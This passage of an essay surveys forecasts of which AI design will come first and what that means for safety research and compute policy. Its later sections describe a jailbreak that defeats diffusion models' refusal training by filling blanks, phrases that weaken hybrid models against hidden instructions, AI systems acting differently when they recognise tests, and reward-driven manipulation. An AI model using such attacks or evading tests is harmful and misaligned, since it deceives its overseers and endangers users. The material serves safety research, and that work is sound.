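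One view is that AI systems capable of doing research help every route. A startup can rent such a system, use it to test neglected ideas with less computation, and have it write the missing software for an unusual architecture. If AI multiplied every route's hazard rate by the same amount, the first success would come sooner, but each route's chance of being first would stay the same.

The opposite view is that research done by AI mainly helps language models, because the AI researchers are themselves language models and the companies that make them decide what they work on. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's own training by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. In the earlier example of three routes with hazard rates of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 a year, if AI triples the first rate and only doubles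 the others, the first route's chance of coming first rises from 50% to 60%.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is better at solving a research problem than at choosing one. TasteVal gives the AI a problem to solve, while TASTE, a benchmark of safety research that Anthropic described in August 2026, tests whether it can pick the better of two research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. If this weakness also applies to AI design, automated research will improve familiar designs sooner than it finds unfamiliar ones. Human researchers could still choose the direction and let AI do the experiments, which would help LeCun's company as much as Google.

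Some milestones are defined in a way that favors the existing design. Suppose the milestone is an AI that can do the whole job of a skilled research scientist, and a language model invents a better kind of AI without human help. Because that invention is itself scientific research, the language model will probably have reached the milestone first, even if the new design is cheaper, more capable and the one everybody uses afterward.

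## How well have people predicted which AI design would win?

Money, hardware and chance partly determine which AI design comes first, so people who judge designs only on their technical merits will sometimes pick the wrong one. A few surveys and one well-known bet show how well people have predicted the winner so far.

### What experts expected before deep learning took over

AGI-09 was a 2009 conference in Washington for people trying to build human-level AI. Three researchers asked 21 attendees what kind of software the first such systems would use. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the choices as neural networks, simulated evolution, probability theory, logic that allows for uncertainty, other mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, a large store of hand-written knowledge, or a combination of these.

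*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority of the people surveyed at a conference favored a combination of techniques. Their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that no single technique had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most. Ben Goertzel was developing a combined design, OpenCog, and the conference attracted people with similar interests.

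The attendees also misjudged how much money would matter. Most thought an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference, and some thought it would slow research. Many expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several wanted modest grants for many approaches, because large projects committed to one paradigm, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer program, had failed. Since then, the most capable systems have come from companies that spent enormous sums on one approach.

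Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from three conferences, a Greek professional association and a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 170 replied. One question asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People could choose as many as they liked:

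| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
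| Other methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method, now or ever | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The shares add up to 474%, so the average respondent chose between four and five of the 17 options. Someone choosing that many at random would have picked neural networks about 28% of the time, but 40% of respondents picked them. Respondents also did better than chance on hardware and data, the other main ingredients of today's language models.

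But they had more faith in cognitive science and in integrated cognitive architectures, which combine separate modules for abilities such as memory and planning. Neither has contributed nearly as much to today's leading systems. Few people may have foreseen that the combination of neural networks, hardware and data would work. If they made each choice independently, only about 5% picked all three, though the true share is probably higher because the three ideas fit together.

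The result looks worse because the survey began in November 2012, just after a deep neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The most-cited authors answered much like the others, except that none of them chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences did.

These answers are hard to grade precisely. The transformer is a neural network, but nobody knew of it in 2012, so people who chose neural networks and people who chose an unknown method can both say they predicted it. Müller and Bostrom didn't consider the list of options very significant. They included the question partly to make people think about what human-level AI would involve before giving dates. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so most respondents probably didn't get their dates by estimating how long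 a particular approach would take.

### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. In an accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

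The news site The Decoder covered the survey under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey question was about scaling alone, and it covered all current approaches, not just language models. A person could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI to be a language model with one new component. Many respondents did expect a substantial change, since 60% thought at least half the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic.

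The survey's prediction has no deadline, and it's unclear what "current approaches" includes. Companies had only recently begun training models to reason when the panel was working. If AGI comes from a much larger version of that training, some people will call it scaling and others a new method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 make the majority's view less likely to be right, but can't disprove it.

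### A bet on transformers

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, made more specific predictions in 2022. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, and Rush bet that it wouldn't, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on their bet.

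Frankle gave his reasons in *Jonathan Frankle*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. He said attention works well and takes little compute compared with the other layers of a very large model, so developers have little reason to replace it. He also thinks useful built-in preferences are hard to find, so they stay in use for a long time. His example was convolutional networks, which MosaicML's customers still used for images and almost never wanted to replace with vision transformers. This example is weaker now, because many models that handle both text and images use vision transformers.

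In a November 2024 interview summarized by TubeGraph, Frankle added that it takes roughly a generation to find a better architecture. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the transformer from 2017. If such replacements happen at random about once every 20 years, the chance that none happens between October 2022 and January 2027 is about 81%. Lindy's Law, which Scott Alexander used to estimate the wait for a new paradigm, gives only about 55%, because the transformer was five years old when that period began.

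Rush explained the other side in an October 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that their core structure hadn't changed in any important way. But a state-space model called S4 was doing well on several tasks, and Rush wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who had worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could invent something radically new.

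Even so, Rush has already said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Companies must plan very large training runs years ahead, which discourages major changes. Chip makers also adapt their hardware to transformers, which makes other designs harder to try. Rush therefore saw the bet as partly about how scientists behave, and he could lose it even if a better architecture exists.

Gu later helped develop Mamba and Mamba-2, and several prominent models now use similar recurrent layers. Rush was right that a small lab could produce an important alternative, but that isn't enough to win the bet.

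Frankle's confidence in transformers doesn't extend to AGI. In the same podcast interview, he said that truly human-like intelligence would take something fundamentally different from a feedforward network, and compared the current approach to building a ladder to the moon. So someone can bet on transformers for language benchmarks and against them for general intelligence without contradiction.

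### How the forecasts moved

In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted a version of the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus. The community's estimate rose from 72% around September 2024, with 13 forecasters, to 98% by November 2025, with 19.

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, traders put the chance at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader had stopped betting against transformers because they expected researchers to mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

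The two sites' forecasts of nearly the same event were surprisingly far apart. A Manifold trader who was sure that transformers would win could have bought shares at 64% in April and made a 56% profit by January. Perhaps few people cared enough about play money to do this. Traders also had a good reason to hesitate, because they didn't know how the two parties to the bet would treat hybrids.

By early December 2026, Frankle was very likely to win the bet. In June, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still called the transformer the reference architecture for serious AI. The hybrids among the leading open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, keep some attention layers, so they probably count as "Transformer-like" in the ordinary sense. The main uncertainty is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architectures of their best models. If these are hybrids, the result will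 depend on whether Frankle and Rush consider them "Transformer-like".

### Would a hybrid count?

The published terms don't define "Transformer-like", and people have asked about unclear cases for years. According to one Manifold trader, Rush said that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, counts as a transformer if those subnetworks are transformers. When the podcast's host asked about diffusion models built from transformer layers, Rush wasn't sure and said he would have to ask Frankle. Another Manifold trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, but the only answer was a third trader's opinion.

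Other questions on Manifold have tried to define what counts as a new architecture. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counted a model as new only if it was at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. Ties went to the transformer. In December 2025 traders gave transformers a 97% chance of still being state of the art. The threshold excludes small changes, but nobody has a scale for measuring such differences, and one trader still had to ask whether Mamba was a transformer.

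The question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which stood at 51% in February 2026, has a much more detailed rule. A hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention makes up more than half of the parameters in the parts that move information between words. Linear attention counts as attention, but Mamba and other state-space models don't.

This rule puts nearly identical layers in different categories. Mamba-2 with its fading factor fixed at 1 is linear attention, so a developer could turn a "transformer" into a "non-transformer" by setting that factor slightly below 1, so that older information fades.

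About a quarter of Kimi K3.1 Pro's layers use sparse attention, and the rest use Kimi Delta Attention. The model is a transformer if Kimi Delta Attention is a kind of linear attention, but almost certainly isn't if it is recurrent. Under the market's rules, unclear cases are decided by how the developer describes the model. Kimi Delta Attention has "attention" in its name, while the closely related Gated DeltaNet doesn't.

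The following table shows how three possible rules would classify a winning model:

| Design of the best model | One ordinary attention layer is enough | Attention must do most of the mixing, and linear attention counts | Ordinary attention must do most of the mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention in every layer | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
| Text diffusion with transformer layers | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
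| Three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer | Transformer | Disputed | Not a transformer |
| Linear attention in every layer | Not a transformer | Transformer | Not a transformer |
| Mamba in every layer | Not a transformer | Not a transformer | Not a transformer |

If hybrids like these led most language benchmarks on January 1, Frankle would win under the loosest rule and Rush would win under the strictest. They could therefore disagree about who had won even if both had predicted the technology perfectly.

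### Writing a better question

A forecast about which AI design will win has to specify the capability being compared. The phrase "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" was fairly clear in 2022, when researchers compared models on translation, summarization and answering questions. Developers now also test models on long software projects and unfamiliar games, and it isn't obvious which of these count as language tasks. A forecast should name the tests and limit the cost of running them, because an expensive design may lead only when there is no such limit.

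It also needs a threshold for architectural difference that two people would apply in the same way. One option is to ask whether the information a layer stores grows with the length of the text. It does in ordinary attention, but not in linear attention, Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. The answer doesn't depend on what the developer calls the layer or which of two equivalent formulas it uses. The test also corresponds to a difference in ability, since models with a fixed-size memory have trouble recalling items from long texts.

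Forecasting questions need a rule, such as a minimum share of layers, for classifying designs that mix architectures. The rule should also cover systems made of several models. The Manifold question about the first AGI, for example, is decided by whichever model does most of the reasoning and planning.

Finally, somebody has to be able to check the answer. Here is a question that meets these requirements:

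*On January 1, 2030, consider the open-weight model with the highest score on a named test at a cost of no more than $1 per task. Of its layers that move information between positions in a text, do fewer than half have a memory that grows with the text?*

A hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer would count as a yes. The question covers only open-weight models, so anyone can inspect the winner, but the answer may not apply to the most capable systems. A question about those systems might never resolve unless developers had to disclose their designs.

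The question also excludes any design without distinct layers or text. A forecaster who wants to know whether world models will replace language models needs a threshold based on the training data or objective instead of the type of memory. Frankle and Rush's bet can't settle that either, because a transformer trained entirely by trial and error would still be a transformer.

### Whether, when and which

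People predict whether AI will reach some capability, when it will, and which design will do it first. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. For example, the scientists who favored the gas centrifuge in 1941 were right that it could become an excellent way to enrich uranium but wrong about how soon.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom. That prediction can be disproved but not confirmed by any particular date. Predictions that AI would reach narrower goals have often come true. For example, AGI-09 attendees expected AI to pass a third-grade exam, and language models can now pass far harder ones.

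Predictions of when AI would reach a given ability have been both too early and too late. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 17% expected human-level AI around 1992. The AGI-09 attendees' median estimate gave AI an even chance of passing the third-grade exam by 2030, but language models passed it years earlier. Their median estimate for research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045, and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is arguably work of that quality. Forecasts can also change quickly. In large surveys of AI researchers listed by AI Impacts, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

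The AGI-09 attendees mostly preferred combined designs, and Müller and Bostrom's respondents ranked neural networks fourth. Frankle will probably win his bet that the leading architecture would stay ahead, but betting on the leader is easier than predicting its successor. Even so, a similar five-year bet in 2016 on LSTMs, then among the best language models, would have lost.

On this record, experts seem better at recognizing a winning design than at predicting one, but that conclusion rests on very few cases. The 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey had read much of the same research, so their answers are closer to one test of the field's judgment than to 170 separate ones. The AAAI prediction is still unresolved, and the bet covers a single architecture over less than five years.

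One correct forecast is only weak evidence that forecasters can predict which AI design will win. Suppose they are either right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and you consider both equally likely. One correct forecast raises the chance that they are right 90% of the time from 50% to 64%. Four in a row would raise it to 91%, but four consecutive five-year forecasts would take 20 years to check.

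Forecasters could learn faster by making many small predictions, such as which kind of recurrent layer will be most common in next year's open-weight models, or whether a result at 1 billion parameters will hold at 7 billion. These would resolve within months and test how well people can predict changes within the current paradigm, though forecasters who do well might still fail to predict what will replace it.

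## What should safety research and policy assume about the first design?

AI safety researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows which design will come first. They can study the design now in use, look for theory that would apply to any design, prepare for a particular alternative, or try to build something safer themselves. These strategies depend on different assumptions about which design will come first and how much time is left.

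### Working on the current design

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for studying "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build from existing techniques without any new insight into how intelligence works. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that AGI would be built this way. He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, but nobody knew how to turn human wishes into a reward. A system trained to maximize a company's profits, for example, might manipulate people or influence the law.

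There is a case for working on the safety of prosaic AGI even if it isn't the most likely outcome. Researchers already know roughly what such a system would look like, so they can start now. If they find that they can't make it safe, companies and governments will have some warning that they need to agree on limits. A different design would also probably share some of its techniques.

Christiano also pointed out that researchers can lose only so much by not knowing the details. Suppose the right safety method depends entirely on some unknown feature of the first AGI, and the most likely possibility has a 25% chance. Researchers who assume it will be right one time in four, so their work is worth at least a quarter as much as if they had known the answer.

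The bet looks better now than it did in 2016. Today's leading systems combine neural networks, text prediction and reinforcement learning, all of which existed then.

### Looking for theory that fits any design

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, were more pessimistic and thought nobody could make prosaic AGI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) proposed working toward that understanding by studying problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

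Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could search that tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

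Existing theory had important gaps. Solomonoff's ideal predictor and Hutter's AIXI both treat the AI as separate from the world it observes, but a real AI runs on a computer inside that world and can affect that computer. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence scores an agent by the rewards the agent observes, so an agent could get a high score by taking control of its own sensors.

None of these problems is stated in terms of a particular architecture, so solutions might apply to any design. But engineers would still have to connect the theory to the system they had built. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that nobody could explain why a practical system solves the ideal problem until that system existed.

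The approach also needs a lot of time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would spend about half its time on safety for machine learning, in case advanced AI came fairly soon and developed directly from existing techniques. MIRI kept the other half for agent foundations, which it called "more agnostic" about how and when advanced AI would arrive. By June 2024, it was arguing for shutting down frontier AI development, and its agent foundations team was about to leave (MIRI, 2024).

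Several members of that team have since joined a new group at an organization called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally puts a higher priority on delaying it. Research on agent foundations therefore relies heavily on superintelligence not arriving soon, though it assumes little about the design.

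### Preparing for a specific alternative

By contrast, Steven Byrnes's work assumes a particular kind of design, because he expects AGI to resemble the human brain. He can study that design before anyone builds it, since researchers can already study brains. He looks for the parts of the brain that produce human social drives, such as compassion, in the hope that developers could build something similar into an AI.

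Byrnes thinks this has to happen early because brain-like AI would give little warning. Language models become useful quickly by imitating people, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out from experience, as AlphaZero did with chess. It might therefore look useless until shortly before it overtook humans. *Foom & Doom 1* guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research.

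That forecast would also rule out the popular plan of having AI do much of the safety research. Byrnes thinks that by the time brain-like AI could help, turning it into superintelligence would be easier than making it safe.

If language models reach AGI first, much of this preparation will have been for the wrong design. Byrnes considers that unlikely but doesn't want to discourage others from planning for it.

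### Building a safer design

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to change which design people build. In 2025 he proposed "Scientist AI" and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said Scientist AI could use the same architectures and raw text as today's language models. Developers would change only the training objective and how they present the data.

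They would mark almost everything in the training text as a claim somebody made, and a much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The model would then learn to explain these claims and facts by assigning probabilities to other statements about the world. If many people in the data say the Earth is flat, the model should conclude that they are mistaken, because that fits better with everything else it has learned. Users could ask how likely a statement is to be true, rather than what a person would say about it.

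Scientist AI would also learn only from how well it explains existing data, and training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. A model rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions could improve its score by making the world simpler, or by misleading people into giving it more computers.

Bengio would first use Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance of harm before another AI acts, and a separate program would block the action if that chance was too high. Later, developers could build an agent by asking Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve a user's goal safely.

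LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to tell coordinated lies across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes it to do that. The argument rests on stated assumptions that LawZero still wants to test by experiment. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor, and agents are the product most companies want.

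The guarantees also require training a model this way from scratch. LawZero could retrain an existing model more cheaply, but would then need experiments to show that the model had become more honest. In April 2026 Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected hundreds of millions from governments, far less than the leading companies' budgets. He hopes a small demonstration will persuade those companies to pay for a large one, but critics doubt that it will come in time.

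The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, raised a different objection. He argued that if ordinary safety work could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, removing the last 10 percentage points would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that even a 1% risk is unacceptable when so much is at stake, and that people can pursue both approaches.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, makes a related proposal to combine an AI with a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a program that checks proofs that the AI's behavior meets that definition. This would work with any design because checking the proofs doesn't require knowing how the AI works. The hard part is writing a world model accurate enough for the proofs to be meaningful outside mathematics and software.

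### Dividing effort between strategies

Suppose a safety method made for today's language models has a 40% chance of working on them and no chance of working on anything else. A more general method has a 15% chance of working on whatever comes first. If p is the chance that a language model comes first, the specialized method succeeds with probability 0.4p, so the two are equally good when

p = 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%.

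Someone who gives language models a 60% chance should prefer the specialized method, which succeeds 24% of the time overall.

If there is an even chance that advanced AI arrives before the general method is ready, that method's chance of success falls to 7.5%, and the specialized method is better whenever p is above about 19%.

Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work might be ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. Early arrival also makes the current design more likely to come first. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and the current design comes first in 80% of the early cases and 20% of the late ones. Its overall chance is 50%, but if early cases count ten times as much, researchers should plan as if it were about 75% ((10 × 0.8 + 0.2) / 11).

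That still doesn't mean everyone should work on the current design. The first few researchers to work on a field's best-known ideas usually produce most of the benefit. Suppose each method keeps 70% of its chance of success on half the budget, which gives the specialized method a 28% chance and the general one 10.5%. At p = 37.5%, splitting the budget gives about a 20% chance that at least one method works, compared with 15% for spending it all on either one. But if halving the budget also halved each method's chance, splitting it would give 14.4%, slightly less than the 15% from funding one method.

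The value of p also depends on what counts as the current design. If a method for transformers also works on hybrids and newer recurrent models, p is the chance that any of these three designs comes first.

### Do safety methods carry over to other designs?

Methods that use only a system's behavior carry over most easily to a new design. Developers can test any AI on dangerous tasks, limit its internet access or check its output. Lean, for example, needed no information about Claude to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude found in November 2026. But whatever the design, a system that recognizes a behavioral test may behave differently in it.

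Designs also differ in whether people can read their reasoning. When a language model writes out its steps, monitors can check them, though the steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model reasons entirely in its internal memory, monitors have no written steps to check.

Tools for looking inside models have carried over better than you might expect. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose took three methods developed for transformers and tried them on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV:

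- **Steering.** Researchers record how a model's internal activity differs between examples with and without some behavior. They then add that difference while the model runs, to make the behavior more or less common.
- **Reading early predictions.** A small added component translates the activity in a middle layer into the model's best guess so far.
- **Recovering hidden knowledge.** Researchers train a model to give false answers under certain conditions, then try to find the true answer in its internal activity.

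Most of these worked, and the researchers improved some of them by using the recurrent models' compressed memory.

In 2025 Nir Endy and colleagues adapted for Mamba a method that depends more directly on attention. In a transformer, researchers can block attention from one word to another and see whether the model still recalls a fact. Mamba has no attention to block, but you can write its calculations as a grid linking pairs of positions, much as Dao and Gu did for other state-space models. Endy and colleagues blocked entries in that grid. Some, but not all, of the patterns they found matched those in transformers. The mathematical overlap between attention and recurrence is therefore useful in safety research as well as in designing new layers.

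Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared what Mamba and a transformer learn. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features that people can often interpret, and found that most features were similar in the two models. The models also used similar mechanisms to continue repeated text, except that Mamba stored information about each word one position late.

Safety training has carried over less reliably. In 2025 Zichen Wen and colleagues tested text-diffusion models trained to refuse harmful requests, using prompts that mixed text with blanks. A diffusion model fills in blanks to fit the words on both sides, so it may complete a harmful answer where a model writing from left to right would have refused. By one measure, based on whether the reply contains typical words of refusal, the attack succeeded every time on a model called Dream.

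In 2026 Alexandre Le Mercier and colleagues described a weakness in models with a fixed-size memory. Certain short phrases made Mamba models overwrite information from earlier in the text. A 52-billion-parameter hybrid from the Jamba family was vulnerable too, but pure transformers weren't. The phrases also made the hybrid worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. A developer who switched from a transformer to a hybrid to save money could introduce this problem without noticing.

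Safety training failed on Dream, a transformer that generates text differently from most others. Yet most of the tools for looking inside transformers worked on Mamba, which isn't a transformer. For safety, a change in how a model generates text may therefore matter more than a change in its layers. The evidence is thin because these studies tested different safety methods on fairly small or mid-sized open models. All of the models also learned from text, so the results don't show what would happen with a world model trained on video or with brain-like AI.

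### Do current systems tell us anything about later ones?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a 2023 post, argues that we can learn very little about aligning AGI from current AIs. The dangerous systems in classic arguments about AI risk make long-term plans and can hide them, as people can. The post concludes that if language models don't do this, that shows only that they aren't AGI. It compares studying them to learn about AGI to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a human.

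The post describes a possible failure in which a developer correctly concludes that language models are safe, then finds a small change to the architecture that removes one of their limitations. The change also removes whatever made the models safe, but the developer still thinks of the new system as a language model with a minor improvement.

Critics replied that an AI doesn't have to be smarter than a human to be extremely useful or dangerous. They argued that an AI with human abilities running 100 times as fast could do more safety research in a year than people have ever done. One critic agreed that ordinary chatbots' good behavior is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but said researchers can also learn from careful experiments, such as training a model to deceive and then testing ways to detect the deception. The author conceded that the post's title might not be entirely accurate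 but mostly stood by it.

The post now looks too confident about language models. It predicted that they would not make outstanding scientific discoveries on their own. That is harder to believe now that Claude, with some guidance from Levent Alpöge, has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The post also called language models safe only under the training methods of the time, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. Today's systems are more like the ones the post warned about, so experiments on them are more informative than experiments on the chatbots of 2023.

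Its warning about small changes has held up better. For example, the blanks defeated Dream's safety training, an old protection, because the model generates text in a new way. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests after changing a design, even if the new design gets the same scores.

### Limits on computing power

Governments can find large data centers much more easily than they can control ideas, so many proposals for slowing AI would limit the computation developers may use. How much these limits would slow AI depends on how many routes to the same capability need large data centers.

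Suppose the main route has a hazard rate of 0.08 a year and a less-studied one has a rate of 0.02. As before, the mean wait is one divided by the total rate, and each route's chance of being first is its share of that total. Now suppose a cap on computation cuts the main route's rate to 0.01:

| Situation | Main route's rate | Other route's rate | Mean wait | Chance that the other route is first |
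|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.08 | 0.02 | 10 years | 20% |
| Cap | 0.01 | 0.02 | 33 years | 67% |
| Cap, and some researchers switch routes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17 years | 83% |
| Cap, and the other route speeds up enough to cancel it | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 years | 90% |

If nobody switches, the cap delays the capability by 23 years on average but makes the less-studied design three times as likely to come first. Most of that increase comes after the first ten years. Within ten years, the chance that the less-studied design comes first rises only from 13% to 17%, while the chance for the main design falls from 51% to 9%.

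The delay could still do more harm than good if the less-studied design is more dangerous. Suppose it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the main design has a 10% chance. The overall risk is then 14% without the cap and 23% with it. To bring the risk back down to 14%, safety researchers would have to use the extra 23 years to cut the risk from both designs by 40%.

The last two rows of the table show that a cap gains less time if it sends talented researchers to less-studied designs, and in the extreme case it gains none.

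### If AGI fits on a gaming computer

If Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could train on about one gaming graphics card, a cap would be nearly useless against that route. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once they know how. Knowing where all the large data centers are and what they are running would then help governments only slightly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who test small models and publish the results.

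Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models will help the people trying to replace them. A researcher who is building a more powerful kind of AI can join the criticism and present the work as a safer alternative. Byrnes would rather campaigners talk about the risks of AGI in general.

By a rough estimate, training such a system could take far less computation than the threshold in current rules. PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. A thousandth of that, in line with Byrnes's guess, is 2.5 × 10^21, which a graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second would complete in about ten months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, 4,000 times the estimate for this system.

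Others think the brain does more computation than one card can match. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second a plausible range for matching the brain, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. A system that ran at 10^15 operations a second and learned for 20 years, like a person, would need about 6 × 10^23 operations. That is far more than Byrnes expects but still below the EU threshold. At 10^17 operations a second, it would need about 6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

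On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a mid-sized company with the right algorithm could train a human-level system without crossing the threshold. Governments therefore can't dismiss the problem just by rejecting the figure of one graphics card.

A second reply is that if such a powerful algorithm needed so little hardware, someone would probably have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but notes that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. Finding an algorithm may also take far more computation than running it. Results from small models don't always hold in larger ones, so researchers restricted to small experiments could easily choose the wrong design. A cap would slow a search that depends on large experiments, though not one that relies mostly on studying the brain.

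A cap on computation is therefore most useful if language models or something similar are the most likely route, and governments should expect the cap to become less effective over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a developer under a fixed cap could do what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. Rules that apply to any system with certain dangerous abilities would cover more designs. But they require someone to test the system before it causes harm, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single training run.

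### Which design would we want first?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the order in which different kinds of AI arrive could affect how safe they are. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he prefers AI that programmers derive from mathematical principles to AI that copies parts of the brain. He wants the developers of the first superintelligence to understand it, and a student who works out the answers to an exam understands more than one who copies a classmate's. He dislikes brute-force methods for the same reason, because large amounts of hardware can make up for developers' lack of insight.

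Today's language models fit Bostrom's description of brute force fairly well. Developers choose the architecture and training method, but they can't fully explain what a trained model has learned. If the first advanced AI is such a model, brute force will have come first, which Bostrom hoped to avoid.

He was less sure about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular person's brain in great detail and running a copy of it on a computer. An emulation might inherit human values, and psychologists would know something about how it behaves. But emulation research also teaches people how brains work, and they might use a few of those principles to build a brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI long before anyone could copy a whole brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe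 of the three, because it would be as messy as a brain but might lack a person's compassion.

If emulation came first, humanity might also have to survive a second transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, explains that people or emulations would probably go on to build a more powerful AI that is not an emulation.

Eth thinks emulation should come first anyway, because emulations of careful, ethical people could think much faster than we do and would be better at making the next AI safe. Eth acknowledges that competition might instead favor emulations that are profitable workers, and that companies in a tight race might neglect safety.

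The disagreement over whether to pursue brain emulation first depends partly on how likely the attempt is to produce neuromorphic AI by accident. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that AI built from scratch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Emulation has a 5% chance, and if it goes well, it reduces the later risk from AI built from scratch to 10%. The total risk with emulation first is then 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), which is lower than 20%. But if neuromorphic AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and trying to build emulations has more than about a 22% chance of producing it instead, then trying to build emulations is riskier than building AI from scratch directly.

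Eth proposes developing tools that help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. Tiny probes that record activity inside and between brain cells might do this, because an emulation needs that level of detail, while a neuromorphic AI needs only the general principles. But the probes would also help neuroscientists find those principles, so the advantage might be small.

Emulation now looks very unlikely to come first. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation would need. Neuromorphic AI is a more immediate danger, since people are working on it now and Byrnes expects something like it.

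### Could competing developers choose the safer design?

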